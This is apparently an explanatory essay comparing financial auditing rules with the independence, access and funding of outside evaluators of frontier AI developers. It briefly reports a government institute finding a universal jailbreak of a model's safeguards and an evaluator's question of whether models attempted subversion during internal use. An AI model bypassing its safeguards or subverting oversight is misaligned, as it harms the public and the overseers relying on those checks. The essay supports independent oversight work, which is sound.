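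An auditor can still give a clean opinion despite a scope limitation if there is another way to get the evidence. After the flood at Tarn's smaller warehouse, the auditor might be able to count the bicycles in mid-January and work backwards through the dispatch notes. If that fails, the auditor issues a qualified opinion or disclaims one, depending on how much the missing evidence could matter.

When an auditor qualifies an opinion because of restricted access, the exception must refer to the possible effect on the accounts, not to the restriction itself. If the auditor wrote only "except that we could not enter the warehouse", readers would have to guess which figure may be wrong.

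The SEC's staff generally won't accept even a qualified opinion if a scope limitation caused the qualification, so Tarn's managers have a strong reason to open the warehouse before the auditor writes an opinion.

AI evaluators face the same problem without the consequences. In spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI planned to release a version to the public and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. The institute found a "universal jailbreak", a method that bypasses the safeguards for many different requests, in six hours of expert work.

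OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own campaigns with external testers confirmed that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks. But the institute could not properly run the tests needed to verify the final version's safeguards, so public confidence in the fix rested on OpenAI's account.

At Tarn, this would be like an auditor finding serious errors in a stock count, hearing that the managers had recounted, and being unable to check the new count. Even if the managers were right and an outside firm had helped them, the auditor couldn't vouch for the new figure without examining it or the firm's work. An innocent reason for being unable to check should make the auditor less suspicious, but the auditor would still lack the evidence.

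The closest audit finding would be something like a qualified opinion, because the institute had tested the safeguards but had not retested the final version, which might still allow attacks that a retest would have found. The system worked in that readers learned about the gap, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 anyway, and no rule prevented it. Transformer argued that the public was relying on a company to evaluate its own work, but acknowledged that the updated safeguards might be sound and that OpenAI had other defences, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts.

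Apollo's comments on its pilot with OpenAI are harder to classify. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reports that Apollo considers its access too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. The pilot still had months to run, so these are warnings about what it can show, not findings about OpenAI's models.

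The PCAOB distinguishes a narrow assignment from a restricted one. Tarn could hire an auditor to report on its balance sheet but not on its profits. This doesn't count as a scope limitation as long as the auditor gets all the information it needs about the balance sheet. The auditor gives an opinion on less, and says so. But if Tarn asks for an opinion on all its accounts and opens only the records for March, Tarn has imposed a scope limitation.

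Which of these descriptions fits Apollo depends on what it is supposed to conclude. If it saw everything relevant to one part of one model's training, it could perhaps report that it found no sign that this part encouraged subversion. But its four claims are broader. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which evidence from part of one model's training can't establish. If OpenAI or anyone else later cites the pilot to support the broad claims, Apollo will be in the same position as the auditor with the March records, who would normally give no opinion.

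Apollo has the right to make this clear, because it may publish the limits of its access and the questions it couldn't assess. The financial rule about wording would help it do so. Readers told only that "OpenAI did not show us the records of other training runs" have to work out the significance themselves. Apollo could explain what could be wrong by writing, "Other training runs may have rewarded subversion, and we would not know."

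### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Altman's own wording indicates that evaluators do not yet have employee-like access. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews were important because employees tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. Internal messages also matter because they show what people said to each other before they knew an outsider would ask.

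Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside evaluators, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. An evaluator may have such access and still have no way to find out what the engineers think is wrong with a model. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

This is a reasonable defence of starting small, because a company that gives outsiders access to its training systems for the first time has to work out security, and a leak could end the programme. It is a weaker defence of restricting what Transluce may say, since OpenAI could run a small pilot and still let Transluce state, in general terms, whether the tests work on internal models.

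Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI began it voluntarily and the evaluators are credible. He also notes that OpenAI presented it as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's promise of 12 September. The Accord's commitment is to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, which is much easier to satisfy than a promise of employee-like access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. The details aren't final, but that assessment should make it easier to tell whether OpenAI is moving towards or away from Altman's promise.

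Fears about secrets reaching rivals seem more manageable than they did in October. METR now has work under way or agreed at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any ban either company imposed on working for two developers at once can't cover whole organisations. Separate teams may be enough, as they are at accounting firms that audit competitors. OpenAI also has protocols for disclosing conflicts and for cool-off periods.

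The full contracts still appear to be private, and the summaries leave important points open. Transluce doesn't say whether it can refuse a redaction that OpenAI requests, or whether the board committee can overrule the executives. It is also unclear which firms Anthropic counts as new, and when its right to approve their reports ends. According to Stan, a contract that Reuters saw states that the developers already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. An evaluator with that right could publish what Apollo and Transluce may have to cut, but there is no public list of the evaluators who have it.

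## Can an evaluator be independent of a company that pays it or grants it access?

An evaluator that is free to publish may still soften a report if the developer pays its fees or can end its access. Financial auditors have long had this problem. Independent directors choose Tarn's auditor, but Tarn pays the fee, and the auditor wants to be hired again next year.

### What a client is worth

In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), the accounting economist Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality by two probabilities: the chance that the auditor finds a breach in the client's accounts, and the chance that the auditor then reports it, which depends on the auditor's independence.

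*Auditor Independence, "Low Balling", and Disclosure Regulation* (DeAngelo, 1981) explains why an auditor can lose money by reporting a problem. A new auditor has to spend time learning how Tarn works, and Tarn's staff have to spend time explaining it. The existing auditor can therefore charge more than the audit costs without making it worth Tarn's while to switch. Suppose the audit costs $170,000 a year to carry out and the fee is $200,000. An auditor who expects to keep Tarn for ten years expects $300,000 in profit, ignoring interest, and might lose all of it by reporting something the managers want to hide. Auditors sometimes bid below cost to win a client, and regulators worried that these low first-year fees damaged independence. DeAngelo replied that the pressure comes from the income the auditor still expects, since the first year's loss is gone whatever the auditor does later.

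Reputation pushes the other way, because the auditor's other clients are paying partly for its good name. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the truth comes out, and a fifth of the other clients would then leave. If each is worth as much as Tarn, silence costs the auditor on average 2% of their combined value (0.1 × 0.2). A purely selfish auditor with ten other clients would lose $60,000 on average, so it would keep quiet to protect the $300,000 that Tarn is worth. With 200 other clients the average loss rises to $1.2 million, and it would report. The break-even point is 50 other clients. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms have more to lose and should therefore do better audits, provided that no single client matters too much to them.

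### Bias without dishonesty

DeAngelo assumes that an auditor knows the truth and calculates whether to tell it. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that unconscious bias is a bigger problem than deliberate misreporting. In one of their experiments, students played the role of auditor for either the buyer or the seller of a company, and all read the same information about it. They then privately estimated the company's value, with a reward for coming close to the estimate of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates that averaged 30% higher than those of the buyers' auditors.

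In another experiment, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting questions. Half imagined the company had hired them, and the other half imagined an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules. They had no fee to protect, so the effect could well be larger with a real client.

Bazerman and colleagues thought this bias does most harm where the evidence is ambiguous. AI evaluation is vulnerable to it because the field has few agreed standards. In its November study of Anthropic, METR had to draw conclusions from evidence it thought was open to several interpretations. An evaluator who likes the people at a developer may, without lying, find the interpretation that favors the developer a little more convincing.

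Disclosing a conflict of interest may not help much. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Advisers who earned more for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more for high estimates suggested about $20, or about $24 when they knew their listeners had been told of the incentive. The listeners discounted the advice too little, and their estimates were less accurate than those of people who hadn't been told about the conflict. Estimating the value of coins is very different from auditing, but the result is a reason to worry about relying on disclosure as the main safeguard.

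### Enron and the rules that followed

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. The total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so on DeAngelo's argument the firm had strong reason to protect its reputation. But Healy and Palepu (2003) noted in *The Fall of Enron* that Enron accounted for roughly 27% of the Houston office's audit fees from public companies. David Duncan, the partner in charge, had nearly his whole career tied to Enron.

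In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew about its aggressive accounting and its dealings with partnerships that its finance chief ran. An internal email about the meeting mentioned that fees could reach $100 million a year. Those fees are a clear example of DeAngelo's expected future income. The partners kept the client. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped one of its technical experts, who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, from advising on the audit.

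Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits. Andersen's staff had destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, Andersen had lost its clients and almost all its staff. The damage to its reputation hurt the firm as severely as DeAngelo could have predicted, but the threat of that damage had not deterred its staff in Houston.

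Nobody can show that the consulting fees caused the failure. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam looked at companies in financial distress and found that auditors with large consulting fees were no less likely to warn that a client might not survive. Other researchers found signs of more flattering accounts where consulting fees were high. Congress did not wait for the argument to end, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, together with SEC rules, now restricts auditors in several ways:

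- **Other services.** An auditor may not keep Tarn's books, design its financial computer systems, run its internal audit or act as its manager. Andersen had done much of Enron's internal auditing and so was partly checking its own work.
- **Joint business.** An auditor may buy a bicycle from Tarn like anybody else, but it may not go into business with Tarn.
- **Fees.** The fee may not depend on what the auditor finds.
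- **Rotation.** After the five-year limit, the partner who led the audit must stay away for another five.
- **Cooling off.** A firm may not audit Tarn if Tarn's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year.
- **Investments and family.** Members of the audit team, their spouses and their dependants may not own Tarn's shares. A team member's parent, sibling or child may not hold an influential accounting job there.

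These rules leave the central conflict in place, since Tarn still pays. Bazerman and colleagues wanted to go further and have clients hire auditors for a fixed term, with no option to dismiss them during it or rehire them afterward. The European Union adopted a more limited rule in 2014, requiring most listed companies to change audit firms periodically, generally after ten years. The PCAOB considered a similar rule but dropped it after companies objected that a new auditor knows little about the business when it needs that knowledge most.

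### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reduce the conflict comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report the results to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to test an alternative, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their experiment ran for two years at 473 plants. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

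1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper readings.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The team also rechecked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the rechecks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, which suggests that some had made up a number that would pass. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system were false passes.

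The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, where they had no client to please, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread between plants), mostly because the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from a regulator that could shut them down, cleaned up. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

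The experiment made all four changes at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. A change in how credit-rating agencies were paid gives some evidence on payment alone. The agencies used to charge investors, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers, and Standard & Poor's ratings rose to match once it charged them too.

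AI evaluation could copy some parts of the Gujarat package more easily than others. Paying evaluators from a central pool requires only money and a trustee. Random assignment requires several capable evaluators, and for some frontier risks there may be only two or three. Rechecks work best where a second team can repeat a measurement, such as on a sample of test runs or transcripts. They work less well for a whole risk assessment, because two honest teams could disagree.

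### The evaluators' own rules

No law sets independence rules for AI evaluators, so some of them have written their own, as American accountants once did with auditing standards. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the network of evaluators that published AEF-1 in December 2025. Under AEF-1, a developer may not control its evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and, with each evaluation, disclose potential conflicts.

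The Forum went further in September 2026 with an open letter to frontier developers. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that no developer own or govern an embedded evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to its findings. It also asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

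| | Auditors of US-listed companies | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Other business with the client | The law bans many services and any joint business | The letter opposes any significant business; AEF-1 bars control by the developer |
| Payment that depends on findings | Banned | The letter opposes it |
| Time limit | Five years for the lead partner | None in the letter |
| Moving between the two sides | Cooling-off period for senior finance jobs | AEF-1's checklist asks about simultaneous jobs |
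| Shares in the client | Banned for the audit team and their immediate families | AEF-1 requires disclosure of equity stakes |
| Who enforces the rule | The SEC and the PCAOB | Nobody with legal powers |

Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages and ignores decades of research on conflicts of interest, while the medical journals' shared policy fits on roughly one. The clearest gap is the employment question, which covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left such a company last month, or has a job offer from one, can answer no. Scientific journals commonly ask about the past few years.

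Some evaluators have had ties to the companies they evaluated. One person who worked on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was talking to Anthropic about a job. A researcher who co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o had earlier advised OpenAI on persuasion risks, and OpenAI lists them as a contributor to the model's system card. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. None of this shows that anyone altered a finding. But under the accounting profession's rules, an auditor who discusses a job with a client has to tell their firm, which then takes them off the audit.

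Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so METR did tell its readers about them. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which could cover a job offer even though the checklist has no item for one. But evaluators then decide for themselves which conflicts are relevant.

A rival of the company being evaluated may also have invested in the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them, but as Bak-Coleman reads the standard, it would not prevent Goodfire from doing the work. Public documents don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Tarn's auditor would rarely face this problem, because other bicycle makers seldom invest in accounting firms.

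People involved in the Forum answered Bak-Coleman's first criticisms by pointing to AEF-1, and that reply prompted the list of loopholes. In its letter, the Forum itself concedes that its conditions are incomplete and calls for someone to standardise and enforce conditions like them.

### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

Anthropic announced its embedded evaluation by Accenture on the same day as the Forum's letter. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic will fund the work directly, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), although the $1 billion is not simply a fee.

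Accenture is also a large customer and business partner of Anthropic. According to Stanciuc, it has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced an Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help other companies adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Anthropic also said the two companies had agreed to invest together in a centre inside Accenture to design new AI products. If Faculty found Claude's safeguards poor, it would be criticising a product that its parent company sells.

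A partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would almost certainly disqualify a financial auditor. In the 1990s, Ernst & Young audited the software company PeopleSoft while its own consultants earned large fees from installing PeopleSoft's software for other companies. In 2004, an SEC judge ruled that this joint business relationship broke the independence rules, without needing proof that PeopleSoft's accounts were wrong. The judge barred the firm from taking on new listed audit clients for six months and ordered it to give up about $1.7 million in audit fees. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic looks at least as close as Ernst & Young's relationship with PeopleSoft.

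Accenture has some reasons to be honest. It uses Claude in its own business and recommends it to clients, so it would suffer if a serious flaw came out later. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, that would be $200 million a year, against revenue of about $70 billion. DeAngelo's argument suggests that a company with so many other clients should protect its reputation. But Enron's fees were a small share of Andersen's revenue too, and $200 million a year could matter as much to Faculty as Enron did to Andersen's Houston office. Separating Faculty from Accenture's sales staff would help, though the SEC's rules generally treat an audit firm and its affiliates as one firm.

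Anthropic acknowledged that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding and is paying directly because neither is available. That is a fair reason for the payment, and Anthropic deserves some credit for raising the problem itself. But it doesn't explain why the first paid embedded evaluator had to be Accenture, an important commercial partner. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could meet those conditions and still have a great deal to gain from its partnership with Anthropic.

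### METR's friends and funders

METR doesn't accept money from frontier developers, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. Its critics focus instead on its donors and its staff's friends.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation from which METR split off. METR's recent income includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everybody involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. METR also accepts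 free use of developers' models, as it did for the Hugging Face investigation.

The social ties are easier to establish, because METR has disclosed them. It says that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. Curi (2026) adds in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

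Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if it were held to an accountant's standard of independence. The comparison is harsh, but the SEC does penalize auditors for close personal relationships with clients. In 2016, Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle two such cases. In one, a member of the audit team had a romantic relationship with the client's chief accounting officer. In the other, the lead partner had become a close friend of the client's finance chief and spent heavily on travel and entertainment with him and his family. The SEC objected that the auditors no longer appeared independent, although neither case involved bribery or an auditor related to the client's executives.

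METR's spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the OpenAI board only after the investigation had ended. That is a good answer to the charge that METR investigated a board member's company, although the marriage was no secret and Christiano had been prominent in AI safety for years. People at AI companies and safety organisations also argue that the field has always been small, and that former employees of developers are the best qualified to test their models. Accounting firms make the same argument when they hire from industry, but they employ hundreds of thousands of people and can usually find someone with no connection to the client, while METR has a staff of about 35, according to Gyges.

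Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the criticism to the Forum's twelve member organisations. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up or support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the charities that paid for checks on oil companies. In its own conflict policy, METR sets staff a good test, which is to imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict and consider whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman clearly thinks many reasonable people would trust it less.

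But a donor's interest is harder to identify than a client's. Tarn's managers want a clean opinion, so everyone knows which way their money might bias the auditor. METR's supporters may own shares in Anthropic, but many of them give money because they think AI could cause a catastrophe, and they might prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. Curi reports that critics object both to evaluators' ties with developers and to their ties with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. These ties would bias evaluators in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect the biases to cancel out.

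Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations. It had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026. It removes anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluations of that developer, and it accepts no funding that would give the funder editorial control. This is much more than most evaluators disclose. But readers of Transluce's coming report on OpenAI should bear in mind that employees of OpenAI's main rival provided nearly a third of Transluce's revenue in 2025. Few investors would call an audit firm independent if it got 38% of its revenue from the staff of two companies and then audited one of them.

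### Access as a form of payment

DeAngelo's argument applies to anything valuable that the client can take away, even if no fee is involved, and access is a clear example. An evaluator with inside access to a developer can learn and publish things that outsiders can't, and finds it easier to recruit staff and raise money. It also spends months learning the developer's systems, as an auditor does with a new client, and that effort is wasted if the developer withdraws access.

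EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. There are good security reasons for this arrangement, but it makes METR depend on Anthropic to do its work there. Gyges points out that Anthropic could remove METR, and that METR's staff know it. The right to publish doesn't remove this pressure, since a developer can refuse to invite back an evaluator that publishes a harsh report.

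Reputation also gives AI evaluators a weaker incentive to be honest than it gives auditors in DeAngelo's calculation. In the example above, honesty became profitable only once an auditor had 50 other clients. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so no evaluator can have close to 50 such clients. An evaluator such as METR depends for its reputation mainly on readers, researchers and donors. They might punish a cover-up severely if they discovered one, but secrecy makes discovery less likely.

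METR's record suggests that the pressure is real but limited. It left some unflattering claims out of its *Frontier Risk Report*, partly to preserve its relationships with developers. But it also told the public that models from Anthropic, which was hosting it, may have crossed an early warning threshold. A developer that expels a well-known evaluator also risks looking as if it has something to hide. The developer could instead make the next assignment a little narrower, or choose a different evaluator for the most awkward question, and outsiders would probably never notice.

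A fixed term like the one Bazerman and colleagues proposed for auditors would help. If Anthropic had to give METR access for two years and could not extend it, METR would have nothing to gain by being agreeable. The drawback is that each developer would need a new team every two years, and the field has few people to draw on. Developers could reduce the waste by overlapping the terms, so that one evaluator is always experienced while another is learning. The Forum's letter also recommends several embedded evaluators at each developer, but its purpose is to let readers see where they disagree.

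### Who else could pay?

Brundage and colleagues want researchers to urgently explore other ways of paying evaluators, and there are a few serious candidates. They also want mandatory disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and evaluators in either direction, and standard terms that stop developers shopping for a friendly evaluator.

The simplest option is a levy. Under a proposal in Tech Policy Press, frontier developers would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, starting with the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Charitable funding, according to the proposal, is too unpredictable and too small. Accounting already uses a levy to fund the regulator, though not the auditors. The PCAOB gets most of its income from a compulsory fee on listed companies, roughly in proportion to their size, so no company can reduce its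 payment by complaining about an inspection. With half a dozen contributors, each would provide a large share of an AI fund. If they also controlled its board, they could agree to favour undemanding evaluators. The fund might then be worse than separate payments, because an evaluator who displeased the board would have no other customer.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to the Gujarat system. A federal clearinghouse would accredit evaluators, collect fees from developers and assign an evaluator to each job, so developers would neither choose their evaluator nor pay it directly. Assignment is probably more important than pooling the fees, because evaluators would still compete to please developers if developers could choose them. The main weakness is that the fees would be opt-in, whereas the plants in Gujarat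 had to have an audit. A developer that expected a bad report could stay out, unless customers or governments insisted on an assessment from the clearinghouse. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy.

After Enron, the accounting scholar Joshua Ronen proposed that companies insure their shareholders against losses from false accounts, and that the insurer hire the auditor. Because the insurer would pay for those losses, it would want the auditor to find errors. An AI insurer could similarly charge a developer more if an evaluator found weak safeguards. But an insurer has a financial stake only in losses that its policy covers. If the policy pays at most $500 million, a $1 billion accident and a catastrophe cost the insurer the same, yet evaluators most need to examine the largest risks. Insurers also wouldn't necessarily be independent of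 the small circle of people in the field. For example, Rajiv Dattani, who co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sits on METR's board.

Governments can pay evaluators from taxes, as Britain does with its AI Security Institute. The institute doesn't need fees from developers, but it still needs access to their models, which they mostly give voluntarily. A government may also want to attract AI companies or use their models, and a new minister may change the institute's purpose. The Federation of American Scientists fears that recent Supreme Court decisions will make American agencies less independent and less expert, which is one reason it wants private evaluators under public supervision instead of a federal testing agency.

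Public bodies can also become dependent on the companies they examine. The Office of Thrift Supervision, an American bank regulator, was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised. Those institutions could often switch to another regulator by changing their type of licence, and the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the agency in 2007. Washington Mutual, the largest institution the agency supervised, provided between 12% and 15% of its revenue. The agency was slow to act on problems its examiners had found there. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress voted two years later to abolish the agency.

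## What must a company disclose when its financial auditor leaves?

Suppose Tarn's auditor made the managers halve their valuation of last year's children's bicycles this winter. In March, Tarn dismisses the auditor, perhaps to punish it for the write-down or perhaps because the managers found a cheaper firm. US law allows Tarn to change auditors for either reason, but Tarn has to announce the change within days, and the auditor can publicly dispute the announcement. No law provides anything similar for an AI evaluator that has a dispute with a developer.

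### From the committee's decision to the auditor's letter

The decision to dismiss the auditor belongs to Tarn's audit committee, not its managers, as Debevoise's *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains. If the committee acts on Monday 2 March, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Tarn tells its stock exchange about the coming announcement.
2. By Friday 6 March, four business days after the decision, Tarn files a Form 8-K with the SEC. Companies use this form to announce important events between their regular reports, and Item 4.01 of the form covers changes of auditor. Tarn can't save the news for its annual report, even if that report is due the same week.
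3. Tarn gives the former auditor a copy of the announcement no later than the day it files. It must also ask the auditor for a letter to the SEC stating whether it agrees with the announcement and, if not, where it disagrees.
4. The letter should be ready within ten business days of the filing, by 20 March. Tarn has to publish it within two business days of receiving it. An auditor who needs longer to set out its concerns can send an interim letter first.
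5. Tarn repeats the disclosure in the papers it sends to shareholders before the annual meeting.

The SEC's Item 304 sets out what the company must disclose and the deadlines for the letter. A version for small businesses appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes In and Disagreements With Accountants on Accounting and Financial Disclosure* (2007). Under that version, an auditor who thinks the papers sent to shareholders are wrong or incomplete can also include its own statement in them, ordinarily of up to 200 words.

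Tarn can't easily avoid the procedure by doing nothing. If it doesn't file, the audit firm must report its own departure to the regulator within 30 days, according to the PCAOB's *Form 3 Reportable Events*. The auditor may decline to write the letter, but Tarn must then disclose the refusal under SEC guidance (2008).

The SEC once required a filing only when a company hired its next auditor. A company in trouble could therefore delay the bad news by leaving the post empty, and outsiders could not tell when the old auditor had left. In the 1970s, the SEC changed the rule so that the auditor's departure triggered the filing.

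### What goes in the filing

Under Item 304, as the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) summarises it, Tarn must disclose:

- whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for re-election or was dismissed, and when;
- whether the board or one of its committees recommended or approved the decision;
- whether either of the auditor's last two annual reports contained an adverse opinion, a disclaimer, a qualification or a doubt about Tarn's survival;
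- any disagreements with the auditor in the last two financial years or since;
- any "reportable events" in the same period.

For the first item, Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, another law firm's guide, warns companies against phrases such as "parted ways", which would hide whether the company or the auditor ended the relationship.

A disagreement counts here only if it concerns accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit, involves the people who make the decisions, and is serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned it in the audit report had it not been resolved to the auditor's satisfaction. Tarn would have to report a disagreement if the partner in charge told its finance chief that the opinion would be qualified unless Tarn wrote down the value of its children's bicycles, even if the warning was only spoken and Tarn gave in the next morning. It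 would not have to report an argument between a junior auditor and a warehouse manager about the bicycles' price. According to Debevoise, a difference that arose from incomplete facts and disappeared once the facts came in doesn't count either.

Reportable events are warnings that an auditor may give even if it has had no disagreement with the company. There are four kinds. In the first, the auditor told Tarn that the company lacked the controls needed to produce reliable accounts. In the second, the auditor became unwilling to rely on what the managers told it, or to have its name connected with their accounts. In the third, it said that the audit needed to be much wider, and in the fourth, that new information cast doubt on accounts it had already approved. In both of these cases, it left before the matter was resolved. Under SEC guidance (2011), a material weakness in controls counts as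 the first kind, even if the company has since fixed it. A lesser "significant deficiency" doesn't count by itself.

Under the same guidance, a company that had no disagreements with its auditor must say so, but it doesn't have to state that there were no reportable events. If a company mentions none, investors can infer that none occurred, since it would have had to report them.

Tarn does not have to give its reason for changing auditors. Thomson Reuters (2015) notes that neither the form nor Item 304 requires a reason, and that companies frequently leave it out. So Tarn has to disclose that it argued with its auditor about the bicycles, but not whether that was why it dismissed the auditor.

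### The new auditor's questions

Some of the rules target opinion shopping, the search for an auditor who will approve what the last one would not. If Tarn asked the new firm about the bicycles before hiring it, Tarn must disclose the consultation, summarise the new firm's views and state whether Tarn also consulted the old firm. The new firm can add its own letter if it thinks Tarn has misreported its views.

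The company may have to disclose more later. Suppose Tarn has another batch of unsold children's bicycles next winter, and the new auditor lets it value them at full cost. If the difference is material, Tarn must describe the earlier disagreement and show how the old auditor's method would have changed the accounts. If that method would have taken another $150,000 off the profit, shareholders will learn that the reported $2 million would have been $1.85 million. The rule applies only to the financial year of the change and the one after it, so a company could avoid this disclosure by waiting until that period ends to use the disputed method.

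The PCAOB's AS 2610 also requires the new auditor to question the old one before finally accepting the work, though it may bid first. It must ask about the managers' integrity, any disagreements with them, what the old auditor told the audit committee about fraud, illegal acts and weak controls, and why the old auditor thinks the change happened. The last question matters because the reason may not be in the public filing.

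Because of professional confidentiality, the old auditor needs Tarn's permission to answer the new auditor's questions. If Tarn refuses, or limits what the old auditor may say, the new auditor should ask why and consider turning down the job. The old auditor should normally reply promptly and fully. It may hold back in unusual circumstances, such as a threatened lawsuit, but must say that its answer is limited. If there was a disagreement or a reportable event, Tarn must also disclose whether it has authorised the old auditor to answer fully.

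Shareholders never hear what the old auditor tells its prospective successor. They see only whether another firm took the job, and perhaps how long that took. If a firm accepts, that is only weak evidence that it heard nothing terrible, because it may have needed the money or thought it could manage the risk.

### British auditors speak for themselves

In the United States, the company describes the departure and the auditor comments on that description. British law gives the auditor more room to give its own account. Under the Companies Act 2006, only the shareholders can remove an auditor before its term ends, by a vote at a general meeting.

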